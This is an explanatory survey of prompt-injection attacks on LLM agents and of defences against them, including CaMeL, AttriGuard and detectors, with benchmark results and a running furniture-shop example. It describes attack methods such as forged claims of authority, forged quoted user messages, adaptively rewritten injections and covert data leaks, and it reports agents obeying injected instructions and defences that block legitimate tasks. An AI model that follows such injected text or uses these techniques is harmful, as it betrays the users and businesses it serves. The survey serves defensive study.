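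Safeguards of this kind have also improved. In an earlier browser test with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its new ones.

Two further comparisons show how much results depend on the test. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time in a coding test that VentureBeat reported on in February, while 7.03% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in July's coding test. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable, or the July test may be harder, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which. When Anthropic used the Gray Swan test, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded at rates of 20.0% against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection put them in the opposite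 order, with rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna.

### What a low rate means when the attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
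| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Reducing the rate tenfold thus means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if each attempt takes effort or money, but posting a review takes almost none of either, and every customer who asks about the bookcase may give the same review another chance to work.

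Measured results usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
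| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) |

The main reason is that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen, with 200 attempts in each. Overall, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was roughly 7.5%. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe any of the scenarios well, and the shop has no easy way to know in advance whether its assistant will resemble the vulnerable one or the other 13.

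An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts. If he sees how the assistant responded to his first review, he can write a better second one. The formula then underestimates his chances, because *p* rises as he goes on.

Thousands of shops may build on the same model, so a text that gets past the model's training in one shop may also work in many of the others. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. An attacker can therefore harm a shop without targeting it.

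### When monitoring stops the attacker first

The formula assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to any that fail, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and may reveal themselves while doing so. Anthropic likewise says its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the details of their target and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

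Suppose that the shop detects each failed attempt with probability *d* and that detection ends the attack for good. An attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, ends in detection with probability (1 − p)d, or leaves the attacker free to try again. If he continues until one or the other happens, his overall chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 1% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of succeeding is about 9%, whereas a patient attacker whom nobody is watching is almost certain to succeed. If the shop detects only 1% of failed attempts, his chance rises to about 50%. With p at 20% and d at 10%, it is 71%. Modest monitoring therefore helps a great deal if the success rate per attempt is already low.

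However, detection rarely ends an attack for good. The shop can delete a review and block the account, but the reviewer can open another account or write from a new email address. He can also practise privately on a copy of the assistant that he builds with the same commercially available model. If he then submits a text that already works on the copy, the shop's logs may contain no failed attempts.

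### Why developers should still use generic defences

One argument for generic defences is that they save developers work. When a model's maker trains it to resist injections, every developer who uses the model benefits, including a furniture shop without a security team. PromptArmor needs no change to the agent, only an additional model call for each tool result. Shi and colleagues point out that it should also improve as general-purpose models improve. By contrast, limits on an agent's actions that are designed for one application take time and skill to build, and they may not transfer to the next.

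Generic defences also protect applications that nobody has analysed. A person who asks a browsing agent to compare prices has not specified which sites it may trust or what it may do on each, so the model's training and the product's safeguards may be their only protection. Reducing the success rate of browser attacks from 31.5% to 3.7% would matter to many such users, even if a determined attacker could still get through.

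The objection to these defences is that people may mistake a lower risk for no risk. David C advises developers to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer sellers who can explain how they reduce the risk. He also notes that marking, training and detection all try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish between them. Generic defences make the shop's assistant safer, but they don't by themselves justify giving it an unlimited refund tool.

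These defences can also make an agent less useful, for instance by removing instructions it needs for its task. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Methods that work on the text alone were efficient but gave no robust protection against sophisticated attacks.

### Attacks that resemble ordinary messages

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filtering inputs cannot be enough, because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which tricks people into giving away information or access. Early injections were often plain commands, such as a line added to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring these, attackers began to add a plausible context and a false claim of authority.

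OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was written as a work email about a company reorganisation, with routine tasks for the recipient and a claim that the assistant had permission to process employee data. It worked in 50% of tests in which the user made one particular request. According to OpenAI, filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, because this would require detecting a lie, often without the information needed to check it.

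OpenAI's claim and PromptArmor's nearly perfect scores concern different attacks, so they do not necessarily conflict. The injected texts in AgentDojo openly introduce a new task, which a guard can detect as unrelated to the user's request. OpenAI's example presents data theft as part of the work the user asked for. OpenAI does not publish detection rates for such attacks, so its claim rests on the company's experience rather than a measurement that others can check.

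The company says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. For the rest, it tries to limit the damage a deceived agent can do, much as an employer limits the refunds an employee can give. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it says that using such a model may not always be feasible or affordable.

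However, greater intelligence would not give a detector the facts it is missing. When the man with the £140 bookcase falsely writes that the shop has recalled it, he could use exactly the same words as an honest customer who has seen a real recall notice. A detector that reads only the review cannot tell the two apart. A very capable model might think of checking the shop's list of recalled products, but it would need access to the list.

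## Why can the same text be an attack in one task and a proper instruction in another?

Whether an agent should follow an instruction in outside text depends on the agent's task, where the text appears and what authority its writer has. "Send the replacement to this address" is a proper request in a verified customer's email about a broken chair, but an attack in a product review.

As with the false recall notice, a detector that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose the shop's agent receives the sentence 100 times, 95 times from customers with a valid claim and five times from strangers trying to steal a parcel. Blocking all 100 messages would turn away the 95 customers, while passing them all would let the agent send five parcels to the thieves.

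### Task, place and author

| Where the sentence appears | What the shop has asked the agent to do | Proper response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email from the address on the order | Settle claims for damaged goods | Send the replacement if the order qualifies |
| Email from the address on the order | Summarise today's email | Mention the request in the summary |
| Email from an unknown address | Settle claims for damaged goods | Ask for proof of purchase |
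| Product review | Either of these | Do nothing about it |

Even a verified customer has limited authority. She can choose the address for her own replacement, but not for her neighbour's.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well current defences handle such differences. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed authority in only one version. For instance, one email said that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while its pair said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Given the emails without any context, two of Meta's injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is a little unfair to the classifiers, which were trained on cruder attacks. Even a classifier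 that detected every claim of authority, though, could not have determined which claims were true.

The researchers then gave the emails to an agent. Some users asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have replied to anyone, and others asked it to confirm receipt. Llama 3.3 70B replied more than 97% of the time when it had permission. Without permission, it still replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed authority. The version of Meta SecAlign built on the same model did worse, at 85.1% and 88.2%, although its makers had trained it specifically to resist injections. (The system prompt also allowed actions that matched verifiable company policy, so some of these replies may be open to argument.)

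### A benchmark with useful instructions in it

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) is a test in which an agent fails if it ignores everything strangers write. It is meant as a harder counterpart to AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the good results for generic defences.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Injection cases | 629 | 560 |
| Average tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |
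| Average steps per task | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Average applications per task | 1.38 | 3.17 |
| Tasks that need replanning | 6 | 60 |

AgentDyn has 20 tasks in each of three settings: shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Every task has at least one third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish. A checkout page may require a one-time code that it sends by email, or GitHub may reject an upload until the agent has downloaded someone else's changes. The agent cannot foresee these steps from the user's request, so it has to change its plan.

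AgentDyn places its injections where a stranger could plausibly put them, such as in an advertising banner on one of its websites. In a comparable AgentDojo task, the injection is in the main text of a woman's personal website, where a defence cannot easily tell whether she wrote it herself.

AgentDojo's tasks favour defences that commit the agent to a plan. If a user asks an agent to pay a particular bill, the agent can decide in advance to read the file containing the bill and then send the money. A defence that forbids every other step will block most injections, and in 91 of the 97 tasks it can do so without blocking anything useful. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions in third-party text, so a detector that treats every instruction there as an attack will rarely block a helpful one.

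### Utility and attack success on AgentDyn

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Kind | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeated request | Prompting | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
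| Marking | Prompting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI's classifier | Detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Limits on actions | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
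| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

With only 60 tasks, differences of a few percentage points in utility mean little, but the large differences are clear enough. Every defence that brought the attack success rate below 5% also reduced utility by at least 23 percentage points when there was no attack.

Meta SecAlign has the best balance on AgentDyn, but it did much better on AgentDojo, where it completed about 80% of tasks under attack and 1.9% of attacks succeeded. Its utility on AgentDyn is also hard to interpret. Without attacks, it completed 55% of tasks, while the Llama model it was built from completed only 10%. Resistance to injections cannot explain this difference, because there were no injections in those runs.

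### How each kind of defence failed

Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard could not separate useful instructions from malicious ones. With Protect AI's classifier in place, none of the 12 agent models completed more than one of the 60 tasks. Such errors do more harm in longer tasks, because each additional tool result can trigger a false alarm. Shi and colleagues measured a 28.4% false-alarm rate for the classifier on AgentDojo. If errors were independent, only about 10% of tasks with seven clean tool results would have no false alarms at that rate (0.716⁷ ≈ 0.096). AgentDyn's useful instructions apparently triggered false alarms in most of that 10% as well.

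PromptGuard 2 interfered little with the agent's work when there was no attack. When it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including anything the agent needed. It also missed enough injections that 27.2% of attacks still succeeded.

Tool Filter, CaMeL and DRIFT depend on plans made before the agent has seen any outside text. Tool Filter removes tools that seem irrelevant to the user's request, so an agent asked to buy a lamp may have no email tool when the shop emails it a code. CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program that cannot add steps in response to what it reads, completed no tasks with any model. DRIFT can approve changes to its initial plan, which probably explains why it kept more utility than the other two.

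Progent revises its rules on permitted tool calls as the agent works. Li and colleagues found that it assigned permissions less accurately when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. This fits Progent's poor results on the shopping tasks, which have the most tools (39), but those tasks are also the longest, at 9.3 steps on average. Eight of the 12 models completed more of the GitHub tasks (34 tools) than of the daily-life tasks (27 tools), so the number of tools cannot be the only cause.

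### How much weight the benchmark can bear

AgentDyn is as one-sided as AgentDojo, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a defence completes 80% of the tasks that the agent can plan in advance and none of the others. It would score about 75% on AgentDojo's mixture of tasks, 40% on a benchmark where half the tasks needed replanning, and zero on AgentDyn. CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn therefore shows only that it cannot do tasks that need replanning. It could still be useful to a shop whose agent only looks up orders and issues refunds by a set procedure, because such an agent may rarely need to replan.

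Li and colleagues also wrote the tasks and decided which instructions were helpful. In one example, a friend's email recommends a website that offers discount coupons to anyone who enters the email address of their shopping account. A cautious employee might well report that email as a scam. The example supports their claim that text alone is poor evidence, but it also means some of the measured over-defence may be reasonable caution.

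Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for instance before requesting a code. This lowered utility, so the researchers told them to complete every task without asking. That instruction makes the defences easier to compare, but it removes one of the simplest ways to resolve a doubtful case.

The default attack in AgentDyn is a standard text presenting the injected instruction as an important message. Newer models resist it without any defence. It succeeded 0.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 71.7% of tasks when not under attack. Adding the DRIFT defence reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% but also reduced task completion to 28.3%, a poor trade-off for most users. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to the scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The researchers concede that their attacks are weak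 against current models and describe AgentDyn mainly as a test of utility.

Three of AgentDyn's authors also helped create DRIFT and PIGuard, so the poor results for those two did not come from rivals.

### Later results

Developers of newer defences have since used the benchmark. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.0% with 48.3% of tasks completed, a better combination than any in the table. It used the standard attack and compared its results with the published scores for the other defences. It, too, found utility loss hard to avoid, because harmless instructions can be inherently difficult to tell from malicious ones.

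In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to judge each proposed tool call together with the user's request and the steps so far. Its training examples included pairs of runs that were identical until one took a safe action and the other an unsafe one. They also included harmless uses of the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to flag a payment tool regardless of how it was used. On AgentDyn, with an agent based on Qwen3.6 35B, the guard lowered the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.3% but also lowered utility from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentDojo, it lowered attack success from 25.1% to 1.2% with no loss of utility.

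Some over-defence comes from how developers train a guard. After its initial training, StepGuard recognised 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. In further training, Zheng and colleagues gave more weight to whichever group the guard judged less accurately. Compared with ordinary further training, this raised utility on AgentDyn from 60.0% to 66.7%, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They did not test the guard against adaptive attackers. *Heads of Security* (2026) also relies on the standard attack for AgentDyn.

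*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides adaptive attacks, in which a language model rewrites an injection up to six times using only each version's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier also cut utility on AgentDojo's clean tasks by a quarter to a half for every model, and DRIFT reduced it from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Over-defence is therefore not limited to AgentDyn's unusual tasks.

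Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. In some tasks, the user specifies everything, such as a new address. In others, the user specifies the action but leaves a detail to a file, such as the amount of a bill. In a third group, the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, so an attacker who can add an ordinary entry to the list does not need text that looks like an injection. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time in the to-do-list group and 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. Against PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2% of the to-do-list cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones.

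### Contextual integrity

These differences can be described using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. A shop can properly pass a customer's address to a delivery company, but passing it to an advertiser would break the norm under which she gave it, even though the address is equally secret in both cases.

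The theory describes each flow by five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions, and the shop's two cases look like this:

| Parameter | Customer's email | Product review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender: who made the request | The person who placed the order | Anyone with an account |
| Receiver: who gets the result | The same person | Whoever lives at the address |
| Subject: whose data or interests are involved | The customer and the shop | The shop, and perhaps another customer |
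| Type: what the request is for | A replacement chair | A replacement chair |
| Transmission principle: what authorises it | The shop's promise to replace damaged goods | Nothing, since reviews are there to inform buyers |

Many attacks falsify one of these parameters. An injection that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and one that invents a manager's approval falsifies the transmission principle. Norms can also change. If the shop began to settle complaints in its review section, a request there might become proper. Someone applying Nissenbaum's theory would then consider how the new practice affects people's interests, whether it respects ethical and political values, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting.

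Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this framework to argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some proper requests. Suppose a customer has moved and emails the shop her new address. In another situation, a thief who has taken over her mailbox sends exactly the same email. If the agent cannot tell the situations apart, it must change the address with the same probability *a* in both. It fails the customer with probability 1 − a and obeys the thief with probability *a*, so

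(1 − a) + a = 1.

A more cautious agent obeys fewer attacks and also refuses more legitimate requests. But the proof does not show that every application must have such indistinguishable situations. That depends on what the agent can check. A code sent to the customer's phone, for example, would distinguish the customer from the thief unless the thief also had the phone.

### Asking what caused an action

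*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking why an agent is attempting a tool call, rather than what a text contains. The software allows the call if the user's request explains it, and blocks it if the agent is attempting it only because of an instruction in outside text.

AttriGuard tests this by running the agent again with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands but keep the facts. If a customer asks what people think of a bookcase and a command in a review leads the agent to propose a refund, the agent should not propose it in the second run. It should still make the call to look up the bookcase. MELON, described in the previous section, also runs the agent twice, but it hides the user's request instead of weakening the outside text.

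AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier steps the same in the second run, so that any difference comes from the rewritten text, not an unrelated change of plan. It prepares several versions of the text, because a light rewrite may leave a disguised command intact and a heavy one may remove an address the agent needs. It also compares tool calls by meaning, because a model may word the same email differently each time.

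On the AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench benchmarks, AttriGuard stopped all standard attacks with four models. It reduced utility by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens. An attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked and had many attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other leading defences. He and colleagues say that the method is not provably robust.

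They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text, such as the to-do list, fully determine the action or a critical detail of it. Attacks succeeded most often on these tasks in the tests by Ma and colleagues. The shop's claims work nearly falls into this group. When an employee asks the agent to settle the day's claims, a customer's email properly causes the agent to send a chair to a particular address. A forged email would cause the same call in the same way, so knowing the cause is not enough without knowing whether the email's author had the right to ask. He and colleagues did not test AttriGuard on AgentDyn, where useful outside instructions cause many of the necessary steps.

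### Could a more capable model judge the context itself?

A person in the shop's office usually knows that a review is not the place to claim a replacement, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to judge this too. Some evidence supports this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once, one that the agent's user had authorised and one that involved writing to an outsider without approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, the newer GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

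Models also did better when they had experience of a particular user. In another 300 scenarios, a user gave a colleague permission to ask the agent for certain things, and the colleague later asked for something else. Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had seen no earlier requests and 7.0% of the time after a series of ordinary ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%.

These scenarios contained no attacker. When the researchers had a second model write deceptive emails and revise them after each failure, at least one email fooled Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The original emails had fooled it in only 0.67%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email, so that the agent mistook the attacker's permission for the user's. The best emails, unchanged, also fooled other models, at rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6%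 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The attacker had the advantage of access to the agent's system prompt and up to 45 attempts in each scenario, though its first email worked 61.4% of the time. Later models such as Claude Opus 5 might do better. When the attacker could use only persuasion, such as warnings about the harm of doing nothing, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but fooled GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, which suggests that better judgement helps against bad arguments.

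Better reasoning helps less against a convincing forgery. A careful employee who reads a quoted message from her manager can look in the sent folder or phone him, but a model that has only the email can do neither, however well it reasons. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore suggest that the model interpret the context and separate software check claims against reliable records. For a request to replace a chair, the software would have to be programmed to look up the buyer in the order database, require a photograph for the claim, and confirm any new address with the customer. A hospital or a bank would need different records and different checks.

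## What does a defence designed for one workflow look like?

A workflow-specific defence limits what an agent can do after it has read untrusted input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require that it be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The agent's answers must not cause harm afterwards either, for example through a link that sends private data to an attacker. A shop's AI assistant built on this principle might still misunderstand a review, but it could not issue a refund as a result.

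Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents, which have powerful tools and take on any task, can offer such a guarantee. Training and detectors make attacks less likely to succeed, but both rely on language models that an attacker may still be able to fool. Similarly, researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image-recognition models robust to deliberately altered pictures and have not fully succeeded. The doubt about agents is a judgement rather than a proof, and models have improved since the paper came out in June 2025. But even the 0.56% attack success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding test is not a guarantee. Instead of general-purpose agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and describe six patterns for building them.

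### Choosing actions before reading the data

The simplest pattern is the action-selector. The developer writes a menu of permitted actions, the model matches each request to one of them, and software carries it out without showing the model the result. The shop's menu might include sending a customer a link to her last order or directing her to the password-change page. Reviews and emails never enter the model's context, so a stranger's injection cannot reach it. A customer can still try to manipulate the model's choice, but she can only get something the shop already offers her. The pattern gives up much of a language model's usefulness, because the assistant cannot discuss an action's result or handle a request the developer did not foresee.

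In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model reads only the user's request before writing a list of tool calls. Software then permits only those calls, although the model may use their results to fill in details. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add another call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

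An attacker can still alter any detail that the plan leaves open, which may be enough to cause harm. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The agent also cannot add a step if it later finds it needs one, which is why defences of this kind did badly on AgentDyn.

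### Reading the data with a model that cannot act

The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of distributed computing. In the "map" step, software gives each piece of outside text to a separate model call that has no tools and must answer in a restricted form, such as a number or a yes or no. The "reduce" step combines the answers, using either ordinary code or a model that has tools but receives only the restricted answers.

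Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the map-reduce pattern to an assistant that recommends products on the basis of reviews. Each model call reads one review and reports on fixed categories, such as price and ease of use, and the reduce step adds up the reports. An injected review can falsify its own report, but it can't affect how the assistant reads other reviews, and its author could do the same by writing a glowing review. Someone who posts 50 fake reviews can still distort the total, as they could on a site without a language model. The assistant also misses whatever the categories leave out, so it might not mention that several buyers disliked the smell of the varnish.

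In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a more general arrangement. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as $ADDRESS. The privileged model can then write a call that sends a document to $ADDRESS, and the software inserts the real address when it makes the call.

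An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot reach the privileged model, which controls the tools. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which the privileged model cannot check because it cannot read it. The privileged model also cannot adapt its plan to the email's contents, even when the sender is honest.

Code-then-execute extends this arrangement by having the privileged model write a complete program. The program can contain loops, conditions, and calls to tools and quarantined models, so it can handle a list of customers whose length the model does not know in advance. Untrusted text can affect the program's values and which branches run, but it cannot add instructions to the program.

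### Removing the request from the context

These patterns give less protection against the user's own words, since the model usually has to read them before it chooses an action. Context-minimisation removes those words from the context once they are no longer needed. In the earlier example of a customer who tries to talk a company's chatbot into a discount on a car, the model first turns her message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, including her arguments for a discount, so the model writes the quote from the query results alone.

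The customer can still influence the query. If the model also summarises her request and the software keeps the summary, an injection may survive in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this problem for a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, and suggest replacing the free-text summary with a form that has no open-ended answers. But removing text means the answer won't reflect anything the query or form left out, such as a request to explain the result in simple English.

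### Why one design does not suit every application

Fixing the agent's plan in advance works well in one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies, does nothing against the main attacker in another, and removes an important ability in a third.

Planning in advance works well for an assistant that manages a person's email and calendar. The user gains nothing by attacking it, because he already has all of its permissions. The danger comes from people who send him emails and invitations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice of steps should depend on what those people write, so they expect a fixed plan to sacrifice little usefulness. One of their example requests fits this assumption poorly. The user tells the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, so the sender legitimately influences what the assistant looks for. An attacker's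 email could lead it to fetch something sensitive and hide it in the reply in invisible characters.

The customer-service chatbot in the study also belongs to a furniture retailer. It answers from the company's own documents, which the researchers assume do not include reviews, so it reads little text from third parties. The attacker is usually the customer, or someone who has tricked the customer into pasting a malicious prompt. A plan made in advance would not stop either attacker.

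The attacker may want the chatbot to show a link or image that sends the customer's data to him, or to say something embarrassing that he can publish as a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest comparing each request with a list of approved ones and removing the customer's message before the model writes its answer. A classifier that only checks whether a message is about furniture is weaker, because an attacker can combine a question about a sofa with an unrelated demand. Ordinary permission checks can keep one customer from returning another's order.

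One example is an SQL agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries and analysis code. The ordinary version reads the results of each query and, if they don't answer the question, writes a better one. The database may contain text from outsiders, so the safer version passes the results only to the generated code and never to a model. Injected text then can't influence a model, but the agent can no longer judge whether it has answered the question.

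Suppose an employee at the shop asks which bookcases customers return most often, and the agent queries a table that nobody has updated since 2024. A model that saw the results might detect the old dates, but in the safer version the model doesn't see them, so the mistake remains until the employee looks closely at the chart. The generated code must also run in an isolated environment, because the person asking the question could try to make the agent write harmful code.

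### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, is a detailed version of code-then-execute. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it corrects a flaw in his dual LLM pattern, which stops attackers from choosing the steps but lets them choose the data that goes into them. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before a tool runs.

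Suppose an employee asks for the invoice that Ms Hale requested in her last email to go to the address she gives there. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
email    = read_latest_email("Hale")
order_no = ask_quarantined("Which order?", email, OrderNumber)
address  = ask_quarantined("Which address?", email, EmailAddress)
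invoice  = get_invoice(order_no)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=invoice)
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second and third lines, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return a value of the stated type. The privileged model never receives the email, the order number or the address.

The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. The address has Ms Hale's email as a source because the quarantined model extracted it from there. The invoice comes from the shop's records, and its permitted readers could be the shop's staff and the customer on the order. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's, since a label does not itself grant permission to do anything.

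Each tool has a policy, written as a short Python function. Before a tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to the policy, which allows or denies the call and returns a reason. The policy for sending email might require that the recipient be permitted to read every attachment.

Suppose an attacker has put an instruction into Ms Hale's email and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The program still takes the same five steps, but the address is not among the invoice's permitted readers, so the interpreter can either block the message or ask the employee to approve it. If the attacker instead makes the quarantined model return another customer's order number, the program fetches that customer's invoice, and the same policy stops it from going to Ms Hale. The policy would also block or delay an honest request from Ms Hale to use a new address.

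Willison values CaMeL because it doesn't rely on another model to detect the attack. The same interpreter can run any program, but the policies are specific to each workflow. Someone has to decide who may read an invoice, for example, and a hospital could not use the furniture shop's policy.

### What the checks miss

A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such a policy cannot naturally express a requirement about the whole task, for example that the shop must send a confirmation after every refund. It may also stop a program at its last step, after the agent has spent time and money on the earlier ones.

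Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the states it could pass through and uses a standard verification tool to test rules such as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted text. If a program fails this check, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model an example of how the program could break the rule and asks for a new program. The method assumes a loop can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

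Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe leaks that data labels do not catch. If a program loads a harmless web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the number by counting visits. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition also reveals something about the secret. They add that CaMeL trusts the user's request, including anything the user has pasted into it.

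### How much work CaMeL lets an agent complete

Evaluations agree that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but they differ on how well the agent still completes its tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, while Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun on the full benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) when there was no attack and 31.0% of the cases with one.

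SecureClaw is a competing defence, and its developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, so their figure may understate how well CaMeL can perform when carefully configured. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to process a tool's result before seeing one, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this, and it had to be added for the original evaluation. Such differences in setup could account for part of the gap between 67% and 29.9%.

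Policies can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without policies, CaMeL completed about as many tasks as the rival. With them, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), roughly half the rival's rate, because the policies were so strict that they made many of the tasks impossible.

Planning in advance can itself reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this loss may continue to shrink.

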